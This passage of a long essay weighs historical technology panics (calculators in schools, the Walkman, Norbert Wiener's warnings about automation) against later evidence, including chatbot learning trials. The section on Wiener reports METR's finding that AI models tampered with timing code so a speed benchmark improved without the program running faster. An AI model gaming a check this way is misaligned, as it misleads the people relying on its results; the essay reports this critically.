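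The evidence only partly supported enthusiasts' promise that less time on sums would mean more understanding. Problem-solving improved a little, but on tests without calculators Ellington found an effect of −0.05 on the conceptual side of calculation, which is practically zero. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an earlier review of 34 studies, had also found little support for conceptual benefits.

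Results also differed by age, which the averages don't show. In grade four, when American pupils are nine or ten, Hembree and Dessart found that calculators made pupils slightly worse at calculating without them. The effect was −0.15, which would move an average pupil down to about the 44th percentile. It rests on only seven studies, but in 1986 supporters of calculators were already mentioning the fourth grade as an exception when they cited the research. The effect for low attainers was also negative, at −0.11, but could be due to chance.

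Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. In tests from 2007, pupils aged about nine or ten did worse in countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use than in those that restricted or banned it, but pupils aged about thirteen or fourteen did better where use was unrestricted than where it was banned. Yet The Christian Science Monitor's *Calculators in class* (2000) reported that eighth-graders, who are also about thirteen or fourteen, rarely or never used calculators in three of the five top-scoring countries, while many used them every day in most of the countries below the average. Countries differ in so many other ways that neither comparison should count for much.

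An English project helps explain why teaching matters. Schools in the Calculator-Aware Number project let children use calculators throughout primary school, but also taught them to break numbers into parts and work with them mentally, and expected them to decide when a calculator was worth using. In a follow-up, Ruthven (1998) found that these pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent in it and used calculators less often than pupils from other schools. In the other schools, daily rounds of quickfire questions had taught children that mental arithmetic was something to do quickly or give up.

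Another English study found lower attainment where pupils had access to calculators either rarely or on most days. Hodgen and colleagues conclude that primary pupils should not use calculators every day, and that secondary pupils should have more frequent, unrestricted access. Saxon could have agreed with much of this, although he would have objected to giving calculators to primary pupils at all.

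The protesters also complained that the research measured only short-term effects, which was still largely true three decades later. Most of the studies Ellington pooled tested pupils immediately after the teaching, and too few tested them again later to support conclusions about retention.

### Whether the warning helped

Schools adopted calculators slowly and with conditions. In 1988 the NCTM asked state school chiefs to endorse its calculator policy, which led to the longest debate of their meeting. Indiana's chief wanted better drilling, and West Virginia's suggested that students should master basic computation before using calculators. The chiefs backed the policy but added that calculators "should not diminish the importance of gaining computational skills", according to *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* (Mathis, 1988). About two months later the National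 Research Council urged schools to use calculators more, a proposal that *Academy Urges Nation To 'Wake Up' And Revamp Mathematics Education* (Rothman, 1989) still called controversial.

Classroom practice was also mixed. At an elementary school in Santa Ana, California, fourth-graders used calculators to work out the bill for an imaginary meal at Denny's, but the school also gave a weekly speed test in the basic operations, with prizes. Connecticut added a calculator section to its eighth-grade tests. In 1997 a teacher in Virginia was still projecting equations beside the words "No Calculators" (Sanchez and O'Harrow, 1997, *U.S. Struggles To Solve Its Math Problem*).

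The studies in Hembree and Dessart's review were all done before the protest, so the protest cannot explain their good results. But the typical study of that period added calculators to mathematics lessons. It did not test what would happen if a school handed out calculators and stopped teaching arithmetic, which is closer to what Saxon feared. One American sixth-grader, who had used calculators in every grade of elementary school, told a reporter that he couldn't do division without one. When he failed to follow long division, his teacher told him not to worry, because the calculator was only showing him the answer. His case matches what the critics described, but it is little evidence of how common the problem was.

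Saxon's broadest claim, that calculators had "a tremendous potential for destruction" of students' skills, has held up poorly. The warning was probably a false alarm for teenagers but partly right about young children. It may have prevented some of the harm it predicted, though nobody has measured how much. People who cite calculators as proof that teachers always panic over nothing leave out the results for fourth-graders and the drill that schools kept.

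### "A calculator for writing"

New York City's education department restricted ChatGPT on school networks and devices in early January 2023, after OpenAI released it in November 2022. A spokesperson, quoted by Ravitch (2023), said the tool might provide quick answers but "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills". Strack had made a very similar point about punching numbers.

People who opposed such bans soon compared ChatGPT to the calculator. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson predicted that it would be "the calculator for writing", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we adapted to calculators and changed what we tested for in math class". Romero (2023) quotes both and disputes the comparison. The College Board, which runs American admissions tests, republished College Board Review's *Living in a Mathematical World* (1991), a defence of calculators, with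 a new introduction about the alarm over ChatGPT. Altman's account is correct but incomplete, because some schools also kept testing pupils without calculators.

That January, Anslow wrote *Kids Will Future Proof Themselves (if we let them)* for Pessimists Archive, with a subtitle calling bans on smartphones, social media and AI in schools "stupid". The post doesn't mention calculators. Its example is MySpace, a social network that schools blocked in the early 2000s although pupils were using it to practise HTML, the code behind web pages. A decade later, many schools introduced coding lessons to prepare pupils for future jobs. Anslow concludes that children will cope better with a changing job market if adults let them embrace new technologies "without interference", and predicts that writers will supply ideas and edit what a machine produces, "just like this article".

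The MySpace joke about schools is fair, but the post gives no evidence that pupils who customised their profiles did better later on. The calculator research also points away from the post's conclusion. In the Calculator-Aware Number project, adults interfered a great deal. They taught mental methods alongside calculators and made children responsible for choosing between them, and the children learned more arithmetic as a result.

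A better argument against the New York ban was that it would not work. The New York Times' *Don't Ban ChatGPT in Schools. Teach With It* (2023) pointed out that students had phones and laptops outside the school's control. New York later reversed the ban. Sidorkin's *AI in Education in the Media* treats the episode as part of a worldwide moral panic that gave way to adaptation once the early bans proved ineffective. But how easily students can get around a ban has no bearing on whether chatbots harm their learning, and if chatbots do harm it, easy access makes the problem worse.

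### Trials with chatbots

The best-known randomised trial took place in a Turkish high school. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They assigned nearly a thousand pupils, by class, to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some had only their notes and textbooks, some had an ordinary chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest had a version instructed, with teachers' help, to give hints and withhold answers. Practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the hints version than with books alone.

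All the pupils then sat an exam without help. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised with books, while the hints group did about as well as the book group. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot had done better with the machine and then did worse without it, a pattern that critics of calculators had predicted but mostly failed to find. The result comes from one school and a model released in 2023, so the size of the loss may not carry over to other pupils or newer systems. But it shows that the calculator's good record does not automatically extend to chatbots.

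Chatbots have done better in other trials. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools, run by Google and Eedi, a mathematics platform. A Google model drafted replies to pupils, and expert tutors checked each one, revising it where needed until they would have been happy to send it themselves. They approved 76 per cent of the drafts with at most two characters changed. Pupils who received these replies did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors alone. The companies were testing their own product, and a tutor read every message, so the result is weak evidence of how a pupil would do alone with a chatbot at home.

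*From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Wu and Yu (2024) of 24 randomised studies, which found that chatbots had a large effect on learning. The meta-analysis probably included few trials of ChatGPT, given its date. *Integrating Generative AI-enhanced Cognitive Systems in Higher Education* (2026) describes mixed results for problem-solving and group work, and cites research in which ChatGPT helped more over one to four weeks than over longer periods. One possible reason is that students work harder with a new tool until the novelty wears off, but growing reliance on the tool would produce the same pattern.

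Some newer trials test guidance on using AI as well as access to it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one by Franco and colleagues (2026), who had 572 students in Nottingham study Esperanto with ordinary web browsing, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and brief written advice on using it to learn. Hou and colleagues (2026) compared undergraduates who revised construction engineering from lecture slides with others who had an AI assistant, some of whom also had a set structure for their prompts. Calculator researchers, too, eventually studied how pupils should use the machine.

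The chatbot trials are also very short. The Esperanto students had a 15-minute lesson and about 20 minutes of practice, and two trials with medical and dental students in China lasted a week each. A longer one, with 69 young programmers, ran for ten sessions. None of these can show what happens to children who have a chatbot throughout their schooling. The English calculator project followed children through the whole of primary school. No comparable chatbot study could have finished yet, because ChatGPT is not quite four years old.

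### Where the comparison breaks down

The comparison with calculators holds where a machine takes over a skill that pupils used to practise. The important test in both cases is how well pupils perform without the machine, and teaching can change the result. Pupils who must attempt a problem before getting a hint are in a similar position to those who learned mental methods alongside calculators.

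Mistakes are often harder to catch with a chatbot than with a calculator. A calculator gives the right answer if the pupil presses the right keys, and a pupil who can estimate will catch most mistakes. A chatbot can state a false date or a faulty proof in fluent prose, and a pupil often needs to know the subject already to notice. This difference may shrink because newer chatbots make fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but the remaining mistakes could become harder to spot as pupils stop looking for them.

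The more important difference is that a chatbot can do a wider range of work than a calculator. When a calculator did the long division, a teacher could spend the lesson on choosing the right operation or explaining the answer. The NCTM's whole case for calculators depended on this shift from calculation to reasoning. A chatbot can also choose the operation and write the explanation, so the shift no longer takes the pupil beyond what the machine can do.

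The skill is also closer to the purpose of the lesson in writing than in arithmetic. An adult dividing a restaurant bill just wants the number, however she gets it, but a teacher sets an essay on *Macbeth* so that the pupil will find an argument, notice that the third paragraph contradicts the first, and repair it. Professional writers may well edit machine drafts, as Anslow's post predicts, but editing a draft takes the judgement that pupils are supposed to acquire by writing their own.

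California's education department wanted pupils to use calculators only for skills they had already mastered. Saxon didn't believe pupils would stick to that. He said that if he had been a pupil, he would have taken his calculator into the cloakroom or behind the building. A pupil who did that in 1986 still had to read the problem and decide which number to divide by which, but a pupil today can photograph the page and have software do this too.

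## The Walkman

Sony released the Walkman, a cassette player small enough to clip to a belt, in Japan in 1979. Its headphones weighed about a sixth as much as usual. By 1982 one in eleven American homes had a Walkman, according to Feifer, who covered the device in the first episode of his podcast.

Anslow keeps returning to the Walkman in Pessimists Archive. In *When the Walkman was Banned*, he compared the early reaction to headphones with the mockery of Apple's Vision Pro headset. He reworked that article as *The Forgotten War on the Walkman* (2025). *Walkman Headphones: from Vice to Virtue* followed in November 2026, with a subtitle about why anyone would have thought the "good old days" were bad.

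The main fears in newspapers of the time were that headphones would isolate listeners from everyone around them and that listeners would fail to hear traffic and get hurt. Some people also worried about deafness. One headline reproduced in Freethink's *The forgotten war on the Walkman* warns of "deafness, accidents and neuroses." The last sounds absurd and makes all three easy to laugh at, but deafness and accidents are physical harms that researchers can measure. Isolation is much harder to trace to one device.

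### The fear of isolation

Philip Zimbardo, the psychologist known for the Stanford prison experiment, said in 1982 that the Walkman was "clearly a socially isolating" phenomenon, like video games. Other psychologists in the same news report suggested that shy people would turn inward and never learn basic social skills. The columnist Bob Greene wrote in the *Chicago Tribune* that if teenagers had to shut out the sounds of the Ohio State Fair, society was "surely ready to collapse". Greene was presumably joking, but a writer and director who introduces himself as the "voice of panic" reads the line on Feifer's podcast.

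A columnist in The Christian Science Monitor had nearly the opposite worry in *Banning the Walkman*. He thought headphones let joggers imagine they were not alone, so they lost the solitude in which people think. A device could separate people from both their neighbours and their own thoughts, but the Walkman's critics seem to have agreed more on disliking it than on its effects.

Anslow took his best quotations second-hand from a 1999 article in *Reason* magazine. One is the critic Allan Bloom's phrase "masturbational fantasy", which Pessimists Archive presents as his verdict on the Walkman. In *The Closing of the American Mind* (1987), Bloom used it to describe the life of a boy raised on rock music, who might be wearing headphones or watching MTV. Bloom disliked the music at least as much as the Walkman.

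Other people welcomed headphones because they made public places quieter. The columnist Mary McGrory wrote that a Walkman wearer might be rejecting her but, unlike people with big portable radios, was not imposing his taste on her. A Singaporean made the same point in The Christian Science Monitor's *Traffic cops, look out for 'Walkman'* (1981), although another called headphone wearers "a menace to traffic". Psychologists and columnists said they feared isolation, while millions of other people bought a Walkman, but no poll from the time shows how many people shared the fear.

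### The Woodbridge ordinance

Lawmakers mostly acted on the fear of accidents. The township of Woodbridge, New Jersey, went further than other places when its council voted unanimously in July 1982 to ban headphones for people driving, cycling or jogging on its roads. Pedestrians could wear them on the sidewalk but had to take them off to cross the street, according to Livingstone's *Bulletin* (1982), a news column in *Stereo Review*.

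Offenders faced a fine of up to $50 or up to 15 days in jail, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Drop those headphones!' Lawmakers take a look at the Walkman*. A wire report in The Battalion (1982), a Texas student newspaper, listed the fine and the jail term together and gave 29 August as the expected start date. The rule first needed approval from the state transport department, so it took effect only in October.

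Robert Gawroniak, the council president, argued on safety grounds that the town had seen many near misses. He told The Christian Science Monitor that it was a pity people locked the stable only once the horse was gone. Feifer points out that nobody in Woodbridge had been hurt by wearing a Walkman. He suggests that the town was receptive to the fear because new condominiums were bringing congestion and changing its character. He may be right, but the residents he interviewed talked about the condominiums without saying they were the reason the council had banned headphones.

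Officials elsewhere had similar stories. Louis Farina, a Chicago alderman, had nearly collided with a cyclist who didn't hear his horn, and said that a young woman in the suburbs had recently been killed because she didn't hear a car. At least nine states banned headphones for drivers that year, by Feifer's count. According to Skrainer in *Do Personal Radio Headsets Provide Hearing Protection*, the United States Postal Service banned most employees from using personal radios at work, partly because headphones could distract them from traffic.

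Sony at first defended the Walkman's safety. In July a spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor that wearers could hear outside sounds and that the company knew of no accident attributed to a Walkman, though he admitted that a user could play music loud enough to drown out street noise. By September another spokesman was calling the matter "basically a question of individual rights".

Farina's own bill passed a Chicago committee ten to none but stalled after opposition from the electronics industry, which held its annual convention in the city. The established businesses in this case were selling the new product and opposed the safety rule, whereas Anslow often explains technology panics as the work of established businesses protecting themselves.

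The bans also drew reasonable objections. Joseph Holsman, a traffic safety official in New Jersey, agreed that people were safer without headphones but said careful drivers seldom needed to sound their horns. Others thought the rules unenforceable, or pointless in New York, where the streets were too loud for anyone to hear much. Deaf people can also get driving licences, so it is hard to argue that hearing is essential for driving. But deaf drivers have learned to rely on sight, while a driver absorbed in a cassette may not be paying attention to anything outside.

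### Oscar Gross

On 7 October 1982, the day the ordinance took effect, a retired widower named Oscar Gross came from neighbouring Perth Amboy to break it. He walked up to a police officer, put on his son's headphones and crossed the street. The headphones were not plugged into anything, but he still got a ticket. Gross appeared on national television and said he was prepared to go to jail for 15 days "just to prove a point".

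The judge fined him $50 and later suspended the fine. Gross complained that he had not had the chance to say he was willing to serve time, and he promised to appeal as far as the courts would let him. Shortly before Gross's court date, a 15-year-old boy in a nearby town walked into traffic while wearing a Walkman and was killed, and Gross dropped the appeal.

Feifer adds that Gross found the death heartbreaking and then praised the Woodbridge ban. Feifer appears to have learned this from a letter Gross's son wrote to him more than thirty years later, which doesn't establish whether the boy would have heard the vehicle without his headphones. Pessimists Archive reports that someone was killed and that Gross backed out, but omits his praise for the ban. The omission makes it look as if Gross quit his campaign because he was discouraged, when he had apparently decided the council was right.

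Feifer admits he wanted "a cleaner version of this history", in which Gross was right and the town looked silly. He concludes that the Walkman was dangerous to some people before "we learned to adjust to it".

### Counting the injuries

Later evidence does not support the idea that the danger went away as people adjusted. Lichenstein and colleagues (2012), in *Headphone use and pedestrian injury and death in the United States*, searched news archives, a legal database and an official injury database for cases from 2004 to 2011. They found 116 pedestrians hit by a vehicle while wearing headphones, about 70 per cent of whom died. Most were male and under 30, and more than half were hit by trains. In 29 per cent of the reports, someone had sounded a horn or other warning before the collision.

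The number of cases rose from 16 in the first two years to 47 in the last two. Part of that increase may be because more people owned an iPod or a smartphone by then, or because reporters had become more interested in headphones. The researchers had no figures for how many people walked with headphones on and weren't hit, so they could not calculate how much headphones raised the risk, or show that headphones had caused any particular death. The true number of cases was probably higher, because a police officer or reporter often wouldn't know or mention that a victim had been listening to music.

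An experiment gives better evidence of cause. Schwebel and colleagues (2012), in *Distraction and pedestrian safety*, had 138 college students cross a virtual street. Those listening to music were more likely to be hit than those with no distraction. The simulator posed no risk of injury and can't measure how many people die on real streets, but the results suggest that music makes crossing more dangerous.

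The 116 cases come to about 15 a year. More than 4,000 pedestrians died in American road traffic in each of those years, so headphones probably explain only a small share of these deaths, even if the researchers missed most of the cases. Still, the kind of accident people had warned about did occur.

### "The price of freedom"

Pessimists Archive calls the death that changed Gross's mind the kind of tragic anecdote that is "the inevitable and unavoidable price of freedom". It thereby concedes that headphones can lead to deaths and judges that people should accept this. Many readers will agree, since most of us accept some deaths from swimming so that people can swim. But this is a judgement about how much risk is worth taking, and it doesn't show that the council imagined the danger.

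People can safely ignore an imaginary danger, as a woman in the 1890s could ignore the warnings about bicycle face. If a danger is real but small, people have to weigh the harm against the burden of preventing it. Woodbridge asked pedestrians to take off their headphones only for the few seconds it takes to cross a road, but cyclists had to do without music for the whole ride, which is a larger sacrifice. Threatening either group with jail seems excessive, and ticketing a man whose headphones were not plugged in looks silly.

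Someone could therefore think that the council's advice was sensible but its penalties were absurd. The word "unavoidable" is also too strong, because a pedestrian can reduce the risk by taking out an earphone at the kerb.

The ordinance probably prevented little. It was still law in 2016, but a later council president told Feifer that the police never enforced it. Gawroniak found the episode amusing by then and said "we have matured in our thinking".

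### Laws still in force

Woodbridge's fame has faded, but some states still restrict headphone use by drivers and cyclists. California forbids them to cover or plug both ears, Florida also restricts headphones for both groups, and New York allows them one earphone. In 2014, a cyclist who blogs as bellspringsteen got a ticket under the New York law for listening to music with both earbuds in while in Central Park. Most states have no such law for cyclists.

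Some local rules on headphones were passed after the Walkman panic. In December 2020, the village of Carey, Ohio, banned driving with both ears covered, with exceptions for hearing aids and for police and fire crews on duty (American Legal Publishing, *Wearing Earplugs or Earphones Prohibited*, 2020).

Rahway, another New Jersey town near Woodbridge, still requires pedestrians to remove headphones before leaving the sidewalk to cross, according to its code on eCode360, an online library of local laws. The maximum penalty, a $500 fine and 90 days in jail, is harsher than the one Gross faced. A ruling by the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (1991) quotes another ordinance that forbade people to annoy others by playing music outdoors without earphones, and also forbade earphones while crossing the street.

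Anslow's title "from Vice to Virtue" therefore describes the law poorly. People came to accept headphones, but lawmakers in several places kept the restrictions most clearly connected to safety.

### Hearing

Joseph Rizzo, who ran the Better Hearing Institute in Washington, said in Livingstone's *Bulletin* in 1982 that portable players were not inherently dangerous. But he warned that listening at high volume for long periods could damage hearing, as loud discos and factories did. Rizzo ran marathons and listened to his own Walkman at a moderate volume for an hour or two a day while training.

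Later research has supported his warning. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that more than a billion people aged 12 to 35 are at risk of hearing loss from loud music and other recreational sound. The estimate draws on Dillard and colleagues (2022), who pooled 33 studies and found that about 24 per cent of young people listened to personal devices at unsafe levels and about 48 per cent were exposed to unsafe levels at loud venues such as clubs and concerts.

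Those percentages measure how loudly and how long people listen, not how many people headphones have already deafened. Venues account for much of the exposure, and the WHO's billion includes a great many people who will never notice any loss. But the danger Rizzo described is real, and turning the volume down, as he recommended, is the right response. A 1980s headline about deafness does not belong in a list of foolish fears, although the claim about "neuroses" perhaps does.

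### Whether headphones made people lonely

Zimbardo has not changed his mind about isolation. When Feifer contacted him for the podcast, he called his 1982 statement "rather prescient" and said technology was putting more and more barriers between people. Some readers of the archive agree with him. One commented under its article that, judging by today's earbuds and social disconnection, "it sure seems like the critics were right".

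The Walkman's critics are right that people now spend a lot of time in public listening to something private. Feifer concedes this when he describes "a sidewalk full of silent people". But someone who listens to music on the bus may have plenty of friends to see when they get off, so the silence doesn't show that people have become lonelier.

Surveys of loneliness give little support to the idea that the Walkman caused a large increase. *Declining Loneliness Over Time* (Clark, Loxton and Tobin, 2015) combined surveys of American college students and found that loneliness fell slightly between 1978 and 2009, which covers the Walkman's whole period of popularity and much of the iPod's. The data show no sign of the damage Zimbardo expected, though headphones might still have made some students lonelier while other changes made students in general less lonely.

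Loneliness among teenagers did rise later. *Worldwide increases in adolescent loneliness* (Twenge et al., 2021) found that more teenagers felt lonely at school in 2018 than in 2012 in 36 of the 37 countries studied. Headphones had been common for three decades by then, so they are an unlikely cause on their own. Teenagers were also using them with smartphones, which offered messages, videos and games as well as music, and a survey of this kind can't separate the effect of earbuds from the effects of everything else the phone did.

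The critics may have been right about a smaller loss, that of conversation with strangers. Feifer says of sharing a train with strangers, "What am I going to do? Talk to them?" Epley and Schroeder (2014), in *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude*, asked some Chicago commuters to talk to a stranger on the train. They reported a more pleasant journey than commuters asked to sit alone, although other commuters had predicted the opposite. The experiment did not test headphones, but it suggests that people who put them on to avoid talking may sometimes miss a conversation they would have enjoyed.

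## Norbert Wiener's warnings about thinking machines

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. From the late 1940s he warned that automatic machines could put people out of work and escape human control. Many of his predictions were about machines that nobody had built yet, whereas Zimbardo made his about headphones that people were already wearing.

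In June 2023 Pessimists Archive published an article by Anslow that calls Wiener "the original AI doomer". Anslow writes that the present panic about AI is not the first, and that the press took Wiener seriously because he was a pioneer in the field, as it now does with worried AI researchers. He concludes that "Wiener's prophecies didn't come true" and that those of the English writer Samuel Butler, a century before, didn't either. Freethink's reprint, *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, describes some of the press clippings, including one headed "Machines That Think Held Evil".

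Anslow gives a single verdict on several predictions, but only some of them had a deadline, and they have not all turned out the same way.

### Butler's letter

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863, Butler argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals or plants. He wrote that people kept improving the useful ones, much as a farmer breeds cattle, and that "in the course of ages" humans would become the inferior race.

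Anslow reprints the whole letter in Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, with an introduction that says Butler expected "hostile creatures". But Butler wrote that the machines would have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice". He thought they would "treat us kindly", as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to repair them and build new ones. He expected man to lose status but to be "probably better off" under the machines' rule than before.

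Butler nevertheless ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. He adds that if readers think this impossible, it only proves that people are already slaves. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, because elsewhere in the letter he claims that farm animals are happier on the whole because people eat meat, and he imagines "a fertile union between two steam engines". He also gives no date for his forecast, saying only that the outcome is "simply a question of time", so he could still be right however long people wait.

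### An article nobody read

In 1949 *The New York Times* asked Wiener what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. Lester Markel, the Sunday editor, disliked the first draft and asked for another. Markel's department then wanted to combine the two, but Wiener was travelling in Mexico, had left the first draft in his office, and gave up on the article. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) describes how an independent scholar found the second draft among Wiener's papers in December 2012.

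Several of the most frightening lines in Anslow's article come from that draft, *The Machine Age*, including the "factory substantially without employees" and the "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". Newspaper readers in 1949 never saw them, although Wiener was saying similar things elsewhere.

Anslow's retelling also treats Wiener's conditional warnings as unconditional predictions. Wiener wrote that the cruelty would follow if people used the new machines while still valuing workers as factories then did. In his last sentence, he wrote that people can "live a good life with the aid of the machines" or "be arrogant and die". Anslow prints that sentence in full but still counts it among the failed prophecies.

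Anslow also mixes up the dates by putting two later warnings next to the 1949 quotations, one about factories that bankrupt their owners and one about automated war. Both come from a lecture Wiener gave in December 1959, which was published the following May. Anslow says Wiener began that lecture by noting that Butler's predictions had not come to pass. But in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) instead complained that people had "flatly contradicted" Butler because they assumed a man-made machine must always remain under human control. He did think his own time was different, since the machines Butler knew supplied only power and the new ones did some of the thinking.

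### Failed and unresolved predictions

A prediction has failed if its date has passed or its condition has been met without the predicted event happening. It is unresolved if it had no date or its condition has not yet been met. One reader commented under the Pessimists Archive article that, since these people gave no date, it is hard to tell whether they were wrong or "predicted something that is still in our future".

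The reader was right about Butler but only partly right about Wiener, who did put a date on his predictions about factories and jobs.

| Wiener's claim | Date or condition | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will do what people ask, not what they meant | No date; applies when people describe their purpose incompletely | Borne out |
| Machines may act faster than people can intervene | No date; applies when people cannot follow the machine in time | Borne out |
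| Factories will need few workers | 10 to 20 years from 1949 | Partly borne out, and late |
| Mass unemployment will follow | 10 to 20 years from 1949, sooner in a major war | Failed |
| Automated war planning may win on points and lose what matters | No date; applies if a war game's rules differ from what the country wants | Unresolved |

A prediction deserves no credit merely for being unresolved, because anyone can say that something will happen one day and never be proved wrong. But nobody can call it a false alarm yet, since the harm could still come.

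### Machines that take orders literally

Wiener explained his first claim with folk tales. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In Wiener's industrial version, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped making bottles.

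The factory in this example does exactly what the owner asked. It has no will of its own, and the fault lies in the request. Wiener thought such results likely whenever people gave a machine an incomplete account of their purpose. He wrote that if they also could not interfere once it had started, they had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really desired and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

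Modern AI systems do something very close to what Wiener described when they are tested. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes several cases. For instance, when METR's staff asked a model to make a program run faster, it sometimes tampered with the code that measured the time. The score improved, but the program ran no faster.

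Wiener's explanation, poor communication, does not quite fit, because METR found that the models could answer, when asked, that users would not have wanted such tricks. Describing the purpose more clearly may not be enough. Wiener was right about how such machines would behave, but the harm in these tests was small because the people running them noticed, and a fake timing result is far less serious than the disasters in his folk tales.

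### Speed

Wiener's second worry was about speed, and it applied even to machines no cleverer than people. A fast enough machine can finish a task long before anyone understands how it did it, and by then criticism is useless. He compared the operator to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees. An off switch helps only if the operator knows in time that he should use it.

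He took another comparison from medicine. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position.

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent out a flood of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while its staff tried to find out what was wrong. The software did not learn and was not intelligent, which supports Wiener's point that speed can be dangerous by itself. Stock exchanges have responded to such risks with automatic pauses in trading, which take effect when people would be too slow to intervene. People can thus reduce the danger if they foresee it and build safeguards in advance.

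### Factories and jobs

In August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union. In the letter, online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, he said a large company had asked him for advice on automatic controls and he had refused. He expected the technology to lead to "the factory without employees" and guessed that a critical situation would in any case arise "in some ten to twenty years". He thought large-scale unemployment might come within two years if a war took workers into the services. He suggested that the union make the machines itself and keep the profits for labour, or try to suppress the idea.

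He repeated the estimate a year later in a *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* article, reprinted by the blog Afflictor. He said that misusing the new machines would make the depression of the 1930s look like a "pleasant joke", but that using them wisely could give people the leisure they needed for culture. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, published the same month, he predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour.

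The twenty years ran out in 1969, when American unemployment averaged about 3.5 per cent. Unions had not taken over the production of automatic machinery, so Wiener's plan cannot explain why the crisis did not happen. He had predicted a crisis "under any condition", so his forecast did not depend on the war he had in mind, which never came. Anslow is right that this forecast failed.

Wiener's predictions about the machinery itself were more accurate, at least in some industries. Harrington (1965), in *Statues of Daedalus*, reported that ten men in 1964 could make as many car engine blocks as 400 had ten years earlier. But a 1960s review in The New York Review of Books cited a government study of the country's 36 largest industries, which found that only 14 could possibly use computers to control production. The reviewer thought an economy in which a handful of workers ran the factories was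 still science fiction. Automation was also slow in the car industry, although Wiener had given the automatic car assembly line as his example. Fiat advertised a car as "Handbuilt by robots" in 1979, but some forty years later robots did less than 8 per cent of the work on Toyota's factory floors, according to Icon's *Why the rise of the machines is nothing to be scared of*.

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who had spent years at IBM, gave a good explanation for the delay. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener and most of his contemporaries had not understood how hard it would be to connect a computer to the physical world. Even a menial factory job depends on vision, which is effortless for people but had proved very hard for engineers to copy. But Samuel added that computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information,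 since Wiener had doubted that machines would soon translate languages or do a file clerk's work.

Anslow places fears like Wiener's in a longer series in Pessimists Archive's *Robots Have Been About to Take All the Jobs for 100 Years*, which the economics blog The Dangerous Economist quoted in March 2023. He starts with a 1922 speech in which the president of the Rockefeller Foundation wondered whether education could "run fast enough" to keep people ahead of machines. In the 1930s Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment", and in 1940 President Roosevelt and the president of MIT publicly disagreed about the effects of automation. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that such fears had "always proved groundless", but a few years later Kennedy's labour secretary warned of workers on a "slag heap". Later examples include the robots of the 1980s, Jeremy Rifkin's book *The End of Work* (1995),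 self-driving trucks and ChatGPT.

Predictions that machines would soon leave most people without work were all wrong, and they are some of the archive's best evidence because employment is easy to measure. Agriculture employed 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000. Yet according to Silicon Republic, the economist David Autor has pointed out that the share of the population in work rose over the century.

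Not everyone on the list predicted that. Keynes expected the unemployment he described to be temporary. Anslow himself says recorded sound visibly affected musicians' jobs. Even when a country has more jobs than ever, a 50-year-old organist can still fare badly. Automation's defenders also made claims that needed checking. Anslow quotes, without comment, Henry Ford's claim that a machine creates 100 new jobs for every one it takes.

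Anslow's conclusion is milder than his title. He writes that people are really arguing about how fast technology will take jobs and how many it will create. One reader replied that machines are now taking over thinking as well, and that "We're the horse now", comparing people to the horses that found no new work after cars arrived. The past century's experience cannot refute this, because people who lost physical or routine work could usually move to jobs machines couldn't do. Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now* agrees that the fears of the 1950s "didn't pan out", but describes how the economist Larry Summers once thought such worries stupid and later began to wonder whether they might be right.

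### War on points

Wiener thought it likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine would need experience to learn from, but humanity might not survive enough real wars to provide it, so its designers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including national survival.

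Nobody has fought a nuclear war this way, so the prediction is unresolved. If generals keep people in charge of nuclear weapons partly because they share Wiener's worry, the disaster may never happen, and a future collector of old clippings could wrongly group his warning with unfounded fears such as bicycle face.

### What people put into a machine

Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, while still working at IBM. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. According to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine's apparent intentions are always the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer has written. IBM sold computers and had an obvious interest in calming the public, but, as with Saxon and his textbooks, that does not settle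 whether Samuel was right.

Samuel was an awkward opponent for Wiener, because Wiener's argument relied on the checkers program Samuel had written for IBM. Wiener had said that such programs could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning, and so escaped their complete control. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) explained how Samuel's program worked. One routine stored past positions and how they had turned out, while another improved the way the program judged a position, and the program was soon beating Samuel consistently.

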